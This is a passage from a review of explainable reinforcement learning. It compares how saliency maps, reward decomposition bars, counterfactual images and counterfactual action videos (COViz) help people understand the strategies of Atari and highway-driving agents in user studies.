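Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, the family of methods used for the Ms. Pac-Man maps. In their online study, the maps helped people learn some of the specific image features a classifier was sensitive to. The Breakout students learned something similar about the extra pixels.

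*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024; peer-reviewed version published in 2025) is a systematic review of 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. It includes the chess test but excludes studies that used videos or measured only people's understanding, so it provides no direct evidence about maps in a strategy summary.

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with giving no explanation. Müller found benefits in 26 of them, no effect in 33 and harm in 14. These counts add up to more than 47 because one study could report different results for different tasks or measures. They don't reflect how large an effect was or how well the researchers measured it, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance.

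The results depended heavily on what people had to work out. Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias or a fault in the classifier, as in the Breakout test. When people had to predict the classifier's answer, no study found a consistent benefit across all its conditions. Müller describes three experiments by Colin and colleagues that all used this prediction task. Maps helped when the classifier relied on a bias and when participants had to learn how it told two similar kinds of leaf apart. They didn't help participants learn why it kept confusing two species of fox, because the maps for right and wrong answers looked almost the same.

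Maps have limits even for finding faults. In one experiment, maps led people to rate a classifier more realistically when it relied on a misleading cue in the images, but not when it had learned from wrong labels or when some of its weights had been reset. AI developers told interviewers that maps helped them form and test ideas about what a classifier was using. But some stopped looking for other problems once a few maps seemed to confirm the first one.

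Müller also found drawbacks similar to those in the game studies. Maps can slow people down, overload them, and make them more willing to accept a classifier's wrong answers. In one medical study, maps led experts to see disease in images of healthy patients.

The choice of saliency method had little influence across the studies, which makes the large differences in the chess test look unusual. Plain saliency maps did worse in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them with extended versions or with another kind of explanation. That count probably exaggerates their weakness, because in about half of the publications in the review, researchers used the user study to evaluate a new technique, and researchers who compare plain maps with their own technique are more likely to publish when it does better.

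## Why a map of attention does not convey a strategy

Participants in the 2021 experiment had to work out what each agent was trying to do. Saliency maps, which show the areas that influenced an agent's decisions, gave them little help, possibly because the maps don't contain that information. The maps may also have looked too similar for all three agents, misled people who had never seen one before, or moved too fast to read. Even researchers with plenty of time may draw false conclusions from saliency maps.

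### One map for opposite strategies

Suppose a blue ghost is to the left of Ms. Pac-Man in a corridor. An agent that has learned to hunt blue ghosts goes left, while one that has learned to flee from every ghost goes right. The table gives invented Q-values for both agents, with the ghost visible and with it covered.

| Agent | Move | Q-value with ghost | Q-value without ghost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
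| Hunter | Left | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| Hunter | Right | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Fleer | Left | −20 | 20 | −40 |
| Fleer | Right | 10 | 20 | −10 |

Greydanus and colleagues' formula gives the ghost a score of 800 for the hunter and 850 for the fleer, so the ghost would be bright on both maps, and neither map would show which agent is hunting it. The maps in the 2021 videos had no positive or negative sign either. A neuron that responds to the ghost could raise the value of "left" in one agent and "right" in the other, and the map could mark the ghost in both cases.

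Researchers have interpreted highlighted ghosts in real Ms. Pac-Man maps both as ghosts she is chasing and as ghosts she is avoiding. The appendix of *Exploratory Not Explanatory* quotes several interpretations that Yang and colleagues published in 2018. In one frame, their map highlights three vulnerable ghosts, and they write that Ms. Pac-Man is chasing them. In another, it highlights two ghosts in the upper right corner, and they write that she stays on the other side of the maze to collect pellets safely. Both maps highlight ghosts, and the difference between chasing and avoiding comes from the game, where anyone can see which way she moves.

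This also limits how much of the 2021 results the argument can explain. Participants saw the maps on top of moving clips, so they could often tell a chase from an escape, but they could have done that from the clips alone. The maps added only the information that the ghost had influenced the decision, which most people would assume anyway.

The Q-value itself leaves out more than the sign, because it combines many possible futures into one number. If one agent is certain of getting 50 points from a power pill and another expects a 25% chance of getting 200 points from a ghost, both have a Q-value of 50, ignoring discounting. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) proves that a trained agent's Q-function is not enough, in general, to recover the future states the agent expects. The paper instead records those expectations while the agent learns. The proof should also apply to occlusion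 and gradient maps, which are computed entirely from the Q-function. It doesn't strictly cover layer-wise relevance propagation, which also uses the network's internal activations, but that method still only divides up a single Q-value.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) makes a related distinction between explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. A Q-value is a prediction, and an object such as the cherry in the earlier example can affect it without affecting the agent's choice. Understanding a strategy requires an explanation of the behaviour, which a map of a Q-value may not provide.

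In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) object that saliency maps explain an action only by the current input and ignore the agent's plan, its goal and outside events. In their example, an agent must pick up a key and take it to the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one occasionally brings a large penalty. The agent might move right because it picked up the blue key earlier, because it is heading for a distant lock, or because it values speed over safety. A map could highlight the lock and the ice, but not the preference for speed.

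Part of this objection doesn't apply to a DQN playing Ms. Pac-Man. The network's input is only four frames, so an earlier event can influence a decision only if it left some trace on the screen, and a map could mark that trace. But training built the agent's goal into the network's weights, so a map of the screen can't show it directly.

Signed maps recover some of the missing information. In the example, the ghost raises the value of the chosen move by 40 for the hunter and lowers it by 10 for the fleer, so object maps like those of Iyer and colleagues would distinguish the two. Separate maps for each kind of reward, like those Anderson and colleagues used, could show that the ghost affects the hunter's expected points and the fleer's expected penalties. Neither kind of map shows the sequence of moves the agent expects to follow.

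*Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner* (2023) adds a second network that classifies the purpose of each action, so researchers can make a saliency map for that purpose. This answers the objection that a map doesn't show why an area matters, but the viewer learns the purpose from the label, which could be wrong. The map only shows which parts of the screen led to that label.

Researchers could measure how much the missing information affects viewers' understanding by showing them the same still frames with unsigned maps, signed maps or maps for each kind of reward, and asking whether the agent is hunting or fleeing. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a survey with a similar question, set in a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost and one pill. An agent called HUNT wins by eating the ghost after the pill, and an agent called EAT wins by eating all the food. People see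 one of two types of explanation and decide which agent it describes.

### Maps that look alike for different agents

Even a viewer who reads saliency maps perfectly can't use them to tell two agents apart if the maps are the same. The three agents in the 2021 experiment had different goals, but their maps mostly highlighted the area around Ms. Pac-Man.

A plausible reason for the similarity is that every agent needs to know where Ms. Pac-Man is and which nearby corridors are open, whatever it has to eat or avoid. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), a later user study, describes Pac-Man as the main source of information for all three of its agents, although they behaved very differently. Its fear-ghosts agent survived for an average of 6,490 steps and scored 944 points, while its blue-ghost agent survived for 708 steps and scored 2,036.

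Huber and colleagues did not measure how much relevance each agent's maps gave to power pills, ghosts or other objects. Their suspicion that the agents ignored their goals rests on participants' answers, and participants might have overlooked or misunderstood real differences. LRP-argmax is so selective that it could also have hidden some differences.

Newer evidence shows that different goals can produce different maps. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier and colleagues trained agents on two versions of two-ball Pong that looked the same on screen. In one, only the first ball brought rewards or penalties. In the other, the agent also earned a reward for hitting the second ball with its paddle.

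Beylier and colleagues added up the relevance of each object and averaged it over 50 game states, instead of inspecting individual heat maps. They compared 50 agents from each version. Their statistic, R, was 0.97, where 0 means the two groups overlap completely and 1 means they are fully separate. The p-value was 0.01, the lowest possible with the 99 random reshufflings they ran. Agents rewarded only for the first ball concentrated on it, while agents rewarded for both shifted towards the second.

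The researchers also tested whether these differences matched what the agents did. They gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often played the ball that had received more relevance, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preference. Some agents played the unrewarded ball, which their maps had continued to mark.

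This experiment shows that maps can reveal something about an agent's goals, but under easier conditions than in the Ms. Pac-Man videos. The two balls were separate objects, whereas different Ms. Pac-Man strategies can depend on the same part of the maze. Viewers of the Ms. Pac-Man videos also had no totals and saw only a few seconds of changing green patches.

Huber and colleagues suggested testing agents that differ in something other than their goals, and Beylier and colleagues' Atari results support this suggestion. Beylier and colleagues trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four learning algorithms, and the agents' relevance totals differed clearly by algorithm (R = 0.93). Their list of objects did not include pills or power pills, so their results couldn't have shown whether an agent concentrated on either.

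In a fairer user study, researchers could first compute relevance totals for several agents on the same frames, then choose one pair of agents with similar totals and one with different totals. The two pairs would have to be equally hard to tell apart without maps. Participants would then use the maps to try to tell the agents in each pair apart. If the maps helped only with the second pair, the similarity of the first pair's maps would probably explain why they did not help.

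### Viewers who misread the maps

Some people in the pilot studies for the 2021 experiment thought an agent was good when it attended to many areas, because they assumed it was considering more information. According to Huber and colleagues, the agent attended to so many areas because it had not yet learned which information was important.

Calling a saliency map a map of "attention" can lead viewers to mistake widespread relevance for carefulness, because a driver who looks in every direction at a junction is being careful. But widespread relevance doesn't always indicate poor learning, since a competent agent might use several distant objects to make a good decision. To tell which interpretation is right, the viewer needs to know what a good player should use.

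Beylier and colleagues' results suggest that what an agent attends to is more informative than how widely it attends. Early in training, their Pong agents concentrated on the displayed scores. They then shifted to the balls, the opponent's paddle and finally, at about the time their play improved, their own paddle. A viewer who looked only at how spread out the maps were could miss this progression.

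Huber and colleagues noticed that people who knew about reinforcement learning or deep learning found the maps easier to interpret. They argue that maps for image classifiers are more intuitive because the viewer only has to recognise which objects contributed to a label. With maps for reinforcement learning agents, the viewer must also infer how the highlighted areas affect a long series of decisions.

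The small AI-trained group in the main experiment also did better with maps in the agent comparison task, which suggests that expertise may help. But AI training was not randomly assigned, so this group may have differed from the other participants in other ways, such as experience with games or patience with unfamiliar displays.

Researchers could isolate the effect of training by assigning it at random. Half the participants would practise interpreting maps and learn whether their answers were right, while the others would spend the same time practising with plain clips. Everyone would then judge new agents, with or without maps. If misreading is the main problem, the maps should help only the people who practised with them. Training would do little if the maps contained too little information or looked the same for every agent.

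### Too little time to read a moving map

Based on participants' comments and the pilot studies, Huber and colleagues also suspect that viewers struggled to follow the agent's attention in a video. The experiment itself had no group that saw still maps, so it could not measure the effect of movement.

Participants could pause the videos to study a single map, but the groups with maps did not clearly pause more often than group L, which had none. People who were trying to read the maps but running out of time would probably have paused more. They may instead have decided that the maps weren't worth the effort and watched the game, which fits how seldom they mentioned the green areas.

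Movement alone is also an unlikely explanation, since the students in Greydanus and colleagues' study learned from maps in a Breakout video. But movement may still have made the Ms. Pac-Man maps harder to use, because patches around a moving character are harder to follow than one clump of extra pixels at the top of the Breakout screen.

Researchers could test directly whether movement makes the maps less useful by showing people the same moments as normal-speed video and as still frames, each with and without maps. The groups without maps are needed because a still frame also gives people more time to study the game itself. Movement is the problem only if the maps help people more with still frames than with video.

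### Testing the stories researchers tell about maps

These problems concern what viewers can learn from a map. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen asked whether the conclusions researchers draw from maps are true.

"Exploratory Not Explanatory" surveyed 90 papers that cited the original work on one of four types of saliency map. Eleven of these made a total of 46 claims about agents based on the maps. Every claim treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the 46 claims came with an additional experiment.

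Some claims would be hard to test at all, such as the claims that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy and that a driving agent "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its goal.

One of the three tested claims is that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, which Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps. To test this, they placed an extra pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training. The agent did not eat the pellet and made its usual moves. This is much better evidence of memorisation than the maps.

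Atrey and colleagues recommend stating a claim in a form that an experiment can test: a certain object is salient, which means the agent has learned to recognise something, and this leads to a certain behaviour. They tested three such claims with Toybox, a set of Atari games in which researchers can move any object or change the score. Toybox changes the underlying game and draws a normal screen from it, instead of covering or blurring pixels.

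The first claim was about Breakout, where players can score quickly by digging a tunnel through the wall of bricks and sending the ball above it. The maps were bright around a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. But it became fainter when they shifted the bricks left and brighter when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

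The result rules out the claim that any tunnel attracts the agent's attention, but the agent may still have learned to use tunnels in certain places. The experiment measured only the saliency maps, not where the agent sent the ball, so it doesn't show that the agent never aimed at tunnels.

The second claim came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, so the agent might have been using the score to choose its route through the maze. Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed score, in four different ways, and followed the agent for 1,000 steps.

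All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score changed over time almost as it did in a normal game. The table shows the correlation between changes in saliency and changes in reward, where 1 is a perfect match and a dash means the paper gives no value.

| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Perturbation maps | Gradient maps |
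|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 | – |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Fixed at one value | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Started at 3,000 and counted down | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.26 |

Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The paper's text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as insignificant, but its appendix lists three of the four as significant. This discrepancy makes little difference to the argument because the correlations are weak and the p-values were calculated as if about 1,000 consecutive steps were independent observations, which exaggerates the evidence.

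The maps correctly highlighted the score, since changing it affected the agent's play, but they did not show how. They looked nearly the same when the agent played well and when it died early, which is a real example of the ambiguity in the invented case of the two ghosts.

The third claim was that the Amidar agent noticed nearby enemies and avoided them. Enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached. Atrey and colleagues first checked this in 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved enemies closer to the player or further away. They concluded that distance had at most a very weak effect on saliency.

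Their tables give the claim somewhat more support than their text does. With object maps, one of the five enemies was clearly more salient when it was close (a correlation of −0.28), and moving enemies had no detectable effect. With perturbation maps, all five enemies were more salient when close in normal play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, although the text reports no correlation. Moving enemies had a small but significant effect for one of the five, the one with the most data. The original impression was therefore exaggerated but had some basis.

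Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but should not count as explanations themselves. Their experiments support this, but they covered only two games and one learning algorithm, and did not include layer-wise relevance propagation.

### When a map predicted what would happen

Beylier and colleagues accept Atrey and colleagues' criticism. To see whether their relevance totals predict how agents behave, they also change the game.

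Researchers compared ten Breakout agents from each of four learning algorithms. By the end of training, DQN and a related algorithm, QR-DQN, directed about 60% of their relevance to the bricks, while A2C and PPO directed only about 20% there. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their points at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which received little relevance, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Three other saliency methods also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks.

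Because the maps indicated in advance which agents would fail, this is stronger evidence than a plausible interpretation of a single frame. But the claim is also more modest than most in the survey. It is that certain agents rely on the bricks, not that they are aiming at a tunnel or planning several moves ahead. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires someone to define the objects first and may miss relationships between them, such as distance and speed, which an agent's response to a ghost depends on.

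### Which explanations the studies can separate

Several conditions in the 2021 experiment could have prevented the maps from helping, and its design can't separate their effects. All the maps were unsigned and moving, the agents seemed to attend to similar areas, and most participants who saw the maps had no AI training.

Atrey and colleagues measured saliency directly, so inexperienced viewers or fast videos can't explain Amidar's misleading maps. It follows from the formula that an unsigned map fits opposite strategies, so establishing this doesn't require a user study. It remains unknown how often this ambiguity misleads people who can also watch the agent move.

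The ambiguity of the maps and the similarity between them are the hardest problems to separate. The Breakout students faced neither problem, because the two agents used different parts of the screen and the question was only which parts they used. We therefore can't tell from the students' success which problem mattered more in Ms. Pac-Man.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) comes closer to separating them. It uses Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different goals and pairs each of 20 game states with each goal, making 80 questions. One of its explanations is a still SARFA map, which removes the problem of movement and focuses on the chosen action. Another describes the rewards the agent expects at each of the next 40 time steps.

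If people identify goals more accurately from the expected rewards than from the maps, it is probably because the maps leave out the agent's expectations about the future. To confirm this, researchers would also have to measure how much the maps differ between the four kinds of agent, because very similar maps could explain the result on their own.

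## What has worked better on top of a summary

In the goal-identification test, saliency maps did worse than explanations of what the agent would do or gain next. According to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, the 100 participants identified the agent's goal from a SARFA map 22.5% of the time, slightly less often than the 25% expected from guessing. For each of the four goals, their most common answer was wrong. They did better with a description of expected rewards (34.9%), and best with a video of the agent acting in a similar situation during training (53.0%).

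The gain from expected rewards came mostly from one agent, which earned more by losing a life quickly. It was the only agent that expected negative rewards. People recognised its goal 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three goals.

That test had no strategy summary. Other researchers have added explanations of rewards and outcomes to the moments in a summary, starting with reward decomposition.

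### One Q-value for each kind of reward

Reward decomposition keeps separate the gains and losses that an ordinary Q-value combines into one number. The designer divides the reward into components, such as pills, power pills, blue ghosts and dying. The agent learns a separate Q-function $Q_c$ for each component $c$ in the set $C$, and takes the action with the highest sum:

$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a,s') \qquad\qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q_c(s,a)$$

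Van Seijen and colleagues introduced this architecture in 2017 to make learning more efficient. Two years later, Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed showing people the separate Q-values as an explanation, usually as a bar chart. In the Ms. Pac-Man agents that Septon and colleagues trained, all components share the convolutional layers, but each has its own fully connected layers. So the bars depend directly on the fully connected layers, which the LRP-argmax maps hardly responded to.

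Suppose Ms. Pac-Man is at a junction. To the left are a power pill and several ghosts, and to the right is a long row of pills. With invented Q-values, the decomposition might look like this:

| Component | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pills | 4 | 12 | −8 |
| Power pills | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Blue ghosts | 18 | 2 | +16 |
| Dying | −6 | −1 | −5 |
| Total | 21 | 14 | +7 |

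The agent goes left because 21 is more than 14. The bars show that it gives up pills and accepts a greater risk of dying because it expects to eat ghosts. An unsigned saliency map could not show this trade-off.

The last column is a reward difference explanation, one of two refinements that Saulières describes. The other, the minimal sufficient explanation, reduces the column to the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. Going left has disadvantages of 8 and 5, or 13 in total. The advantage of 16 from blue ghosts outweighs them, so the explanation would mention only the ghosts.

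Showing bars only for the chosen action can mislead. If every move were expected to earn 18 points from ghosts, the ghost bar would be the tallest for whichever move the agent chose, but it would not explain the choice. Users could see this only by comparing the bars with those for another action.

The bars may also be poor forecasts. In the original architecture, each component's Q-function assumes that the agent will later take the best actions for that component:

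$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')\right]$$

If one corridor has pills worth 10 and another has a power pill worth 5, the two bars could show 10 and 5 even though the agent can enter only one corridor. Septon and colleagues write that they updated each component individually, which suggests that their bars work this way. Such bars still show the numbers that determine the agent's choice, but not necessarily the rewards it will collect.

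*How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) reports that the agent in Anderson and colleagues' strategy game instead used SARSA, an algorithm that updates each component from the actions the agent actually takes. This explains how random attacks during training left exaggerated penalties in its reward bars.

### The Ms. Pac-Man experiment with bars instead of maps

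Septon and colleagues repeated the two-by-two design of the 2021 experiment but replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. In the notation of Huber's dissertation, the four groups are L (random moments), H (HIGHLIGHTS), L+RD and H+RD, where RD stands for reward decomposition.

The experiment ran twice, once with a highway task and once with Ms. Pac-Man, and 164 people were recruited each time. After excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, 127 remained for the highway task and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man.

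In the highway simulation, the agent drives a green car among blue ones on a road with several lanes. It receives an array of 25 numbers instead of an image and has five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. Septon and colleagues trained four agents with different rewards, all with a penalty of 3 for a crash:

| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-most lane |
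|---|---|---|---|
| The Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The three Ms. Pac-Man agents put the most weight on normal pills, power pills or blue ghosts. Participants saw eight moments for each highway agent and five for each Ms. Pac-Man agent. The bars covered all five actions in the highway experiment but only the chosen action in Ms. Pac-Man, where several joystick actions have the same effect.

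For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or whether it gave both equal priority. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time.

Reward bars improved accuracy in both experiments. In the highway experiment, both groups with bars did significantly better than both groups without them, with p-values from 0.014 to 0.018. In Ms. Pac-Man, the same four comparisons all had p-values below 0.001. If the Ms. Pac-Man groups were about equal in size, the effect sizes were between 0.5 and 0.7, whereas the most promising effects of saliency maps in the 2021 experiment were about 0.2.

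HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, where group H beat group L (p = 0.002). Septon and colleagues suggest that the choice of moments did not matter in the highway environment because agents there had too few distinct ways to behave. HIGHLIGHTS with bars did not significantly outperform random moments with bars in either experiment.

The combination seemed more useful when an agent's preferences were close. Fast and Furious, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The blue-ghost agent in Ms. Pac-Man had similar Q-values for ghosts and normal pills. The table shows the share of correct answers in these two cases:

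| Group | Fast and Furious | Ghosts over normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| L: random moments, video | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| H: HIGHLIGHTS, video | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| L+RD: random moments, bars | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| H+RD: HIGHLIGHTS, bars | 0.55 | 0.31 |

In the highway environment, participants who saw only videos did no better than guessing. An agent that prioritizes speed may have to change lanes often to overtake, so a viewer could easily think that changing lanes is its goal. The bars clearly helped, but the additional gain from HIGHLIGHTS is uncertain. The difference between 0.55 and 0.44 has an approximate 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.28, based on the published intervals for each group.

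The combination has even less support in the Ms. Pac-Man case. The H+RD group, which saw bars added to the HIGHLIGHTS moments, scored almost the same as the H group, and neither did better than guessing. Two nearly equal bars may have been as hard to interpret as the video.

Participants' satisfaction did not reflect these differences in accuracy. On the highway, the four groups gave similar ratings. In Ms. Pac-Man, group L's average rating was 4.93 out of 7 and the other three groups' averages were between 5.34 and 5.39, but Huber reports that this difference was not significant. Group H was as satisfied as the groups with bars even though it made more mistakes.

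### Whether the bars were better than the maps

Septon and colleagues suggest that reward bars helped more than saliency maps had because the bars directly show what the agent expects to gain and come from the Q-values it uses to choose actions.

These reasons are plausible, but the two experiments differ in other ways. The 2021 experiment showed the maps on video clips. Septon and colleagues showed the bars beside still images because people need time to read the bars. Participants with bars could study each moment for as long as they liked but, unlike participants without bars, did not see the ten states before and after it. No group saw still images without bars or clips with bars, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the bars from the effect of the format.

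The task also suited the bars, because participants had to rank the agent's preferences among rewards and the bars showed the agent's expected reward of each kind. One participant explained that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills". Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been too well suited to the task, which could also explain why HIGHLIGHTS added so little.

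In Ms. Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues decided on the correct answers by watching several full games and examining the agents' Q-values, the numbers behind the bars. A participant who read the bars correctly was therefore using much of the same evidence as the researchers. The researchers could not infer each agent's preferences directly from its weights. For example, the agent with equal weights concentrated on normal pills, the least valuable item, because the maze contains so many of them. On the highway, the rewards used in training gave a more independent answer, and the bars helped there too.

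Reward bars also require someone to divide the reward into meaningful parts and train the agent with them, which saliency maps don't, so nobody can add bars to an existing agent that learned from a single score. The reward is easy to divide in games with pills and ghosts. Dividing it did not seem to harm learning when Septon and colleagues checked in the highway environment, where a standard agent earned an average reward of 38 and an agent trained with the divided reward earned 39.

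Huber compares the three user studies in his dissertation by the share of the maximum score that participants reached on tasks that required understanding an agent's strategy. Participants reached 37% with saliency maps, about 50% with counterfactual images and 60% with reward bars. Huber considers the reward bar result the first empirical evidence in reinforcement learning that explanations built into an agent are preferable to those added afterwards.

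However, the percentages come from studies with different agents, questions and scoring rules. In the study of bars, participants could get a third of the answers right by guessing, but in the study of maps, they lost points for wrong choices. The ranking may be correct, but we can't establish it from these percentages.

No known study has added both saliency maps and reward bars to the same summaries. The strategy-game study used both for the same decisions, but without a summary. A direct comparison would need one set of agents trained with decomposed rewards, and the same still images shown with maps, bars, both or neither. It should also include a question whose answer neither explanation shows, such as what the agent will do next in a new state.

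### Altered screens that would lead to another action

Counterfactual images provide some evidence that an explanation added after training can also help. These images alter the screen just enough to change the agent's action. *GANterfactual-RL* produces them with a generator trained on screens grouped by the action the agent took in each, and it works with an agent that learned from an ordinary score.

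Huber describes an experiment in which everyone saw the same kind of still images, five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV states for each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The control group saw only these states and the agent's actions. The other two groups could move a slider to turn each state into a counterfactual image, made either with *GANterfactual-RL* or with an older method. Participants then named the objects that mattered most to each agent, with one point available per agent:

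| Group | People analysed | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactual images | 30 | 0.80 |
| Older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| *GANterfactual-RL* | 23 | 1.65 |

The newer images produced a significant gain over the control group (p = 0.001) and over the older method (p = 0.038). This test is cleaner than the one for reward bars because the control group also saw still images and nothing on screen named the agent's rewards.

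The exclusions may have exaggerated the gain. Each group began with 30 people, but Huber and colleagues removed participants who never looked at a counterfactual image, a rule that could not apply to the control group. If the seven people removed from the *GANterfactual-RL* group had averaged 0.80, as the control group did, their group's average would have been about 1.45, still much higher than the control group's.

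In a separate check on the same three agents, between 46% and 59% of the new method's counterfactual images led the agent to the intended action, compared with 20% to 28% for the older method. Participants complained about visual errors, and both groups that saw counterfactual images were less satisfied than the control group. The images also didn't help people choose the better agent for surviving or scoring points. Huber suggests that this choice also requires knowing which strategy works best in the game, since an agent that survives longer does not always score more.

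### Showing what another action would have led to

Another approach is to compare different actions in the same situation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduced COViz, which shows what happened after the agent's chosen action alongside what would have happened after its second choice. COViz extends DISAGREEMENTS, which compares two agents from the same state, by comparing two actions of one agent.

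COViz works in a simulator that can return to an earlier state:

1. At each state, it finds the agent's best and second-best actions.
2. It makes the agent take the second-best action and then lets the agent follow its normal policy for a fixed number of steps, which was seven in the experiments.
3. It saves this alternative trajectory, returns to the original state and continues with the best action.
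4. After 200 simulated drives, it ranks the states by how much the two outcomes differ and puts the top ones in a summary.

The importance of a state $s_i$ is the difference between the values of the two states that the agent has reached after $k$ steps:

$$I(s_i) = \left|V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})\right|$$

Here $p$ marks the trajectory that began with the agent's choice, $q$ marks the alternative, and $V$ is the agent's estimate of how good a state is. If the choice leads to a state worth 40 and the alternative to one worth 25, the score is 15.

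Amitai and colleagues first considered choosing states by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. On the highway, this often selected moments when the agent had a strong incentive to return to its original path after one different action, so the two trajectories looked almost identical and explained little. In the finished videos, a red rectangle started on top of the real car and moved away from it to show where the car would have gone.

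They tested COViz with three highway agents that had the same rewards as the first three in the table above. Participants watched four scenes per agent and judged its preferences among the rewards. For the first experiment, they recruited 147 people and analysed data from 115. Each person saw one type of explanation, and a control group saw only the summary. For the second, they recruited 50 people and analysed data from 49. Each person saw all three types of local explanation, with different agents.

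| Explanation | Correct answers, first experiment | Correct answers, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | 0.31 | – |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination did significantly better than either explanation alone in both experiments (p < 0.001), and better than the summary alone in the first (p = 0.002). COViz and reward bars did not differ significantly. Amitai and colleagues say both scored better than random, which fits a question with three possible answers. By that standard, people who saw only the summary did no better than guessing.

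The article does not report whether COViz or the bars alone significantly outperformed the summary. In the first experiment, their separate gains were 0.11 and 0.14, and the gain from using both was 0.33. The combined gain is more than the sum of the separate gains, but with about 30 people per group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Part of the benefit may also have come from the additional bars. Participants who saw reward decomposition alone got bars only for the chosen action, while those who saw the combination got bars for both the chosen action and the alternative, as well as the video of the two outcomes. Being able to compare the rewards directly might have helped even without the video. Separating these effects would require a group with both sets of bars and no COViz video.

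The combination helped most with the agent that earned 8 points for being in the right-most lane and 3 for changing lanes. A car often has to change lanes to reach the right-most one, so the two preferences are hard to tell apart by watching it drive. When Amitai and colleagues repeated the first experiment with randomly chosen states, all the local explanations helped if the states were informative, but only the combination did better than chance if they were not.

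Participants did not necessarily prefer the explanations that helped them most. In the second experiment, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first, and 26 ranked the combination last. One called it "too confusing for me". Participants always saw the combination last, so practice could have improved their accuracy with it and tiredness could have lowered its ranking. The first experiment had no such order effect. The group that saw only the summary answered least accurately but gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

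These results come from one simple driving game. The method also needs a simulator that can replay a moment with a different action, which is easy in a game but harder with a real car. When the agent can quickly undo a single different action, Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of different actions instead.

### Explanations built from play data

Reward bars, counterfactual images and COViz explain individual decisions. Researchers can also add information collected over many games, such as how often each situation occurs.

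The data for such explanations is easy to collect while an agent plays. *The Atari Data Scraper* (Pierson, Ventura and Taylor, 2021) presents a program that observes a deep reinforcement learning agent and records data for later analysis. In a master's thesis at Washington State University, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, Pierson trained eight DQN agents and modified HIGHLIGHTS-DIV so that it produced the usual video summaries and also gathered a broad range of data about how the agents interacted with Ms. Pac-Man. Pierson used this data to build an alternative explanation.

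The user study had 232 participants, who each answered questions about two of four agents. One group saw the video summaries, another saw the explanation based on play data, and a third saw both. The questions covered more than those in most studies of summaries. Participants had to predict the agents' next moves, identify the regions of the maze that mattered to them, recognise what put them at risk and judge their overall ability.

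The explanations built from data led to more correct answers about the agents and their strategies, although which explanation helped most depended on the context. The result is relevant to saliency maps because one question asked about important regions, which a map is supposed to show. But Pierson did not test maps, and every participant received some explanation, so the study compares the video and the data only with each other.

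The study also found that people's reported trust in an assessment did not directly match how well they performed. Pierson concludes that researchers should measure trust and effectiveness separately. *Comparing explanations in RL* (Pierson, Arendt and colleagues, 2024) is a later journal article on this research. People's ratings of their own understanding can also be misleading. In the goal-identification test, participants said they understood the SARFA maps better than the descriptions of expected rewards (3.23 versus 3.01 out of 5), even though they identified fewer goals with the maps.

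## Giving explanations in layers

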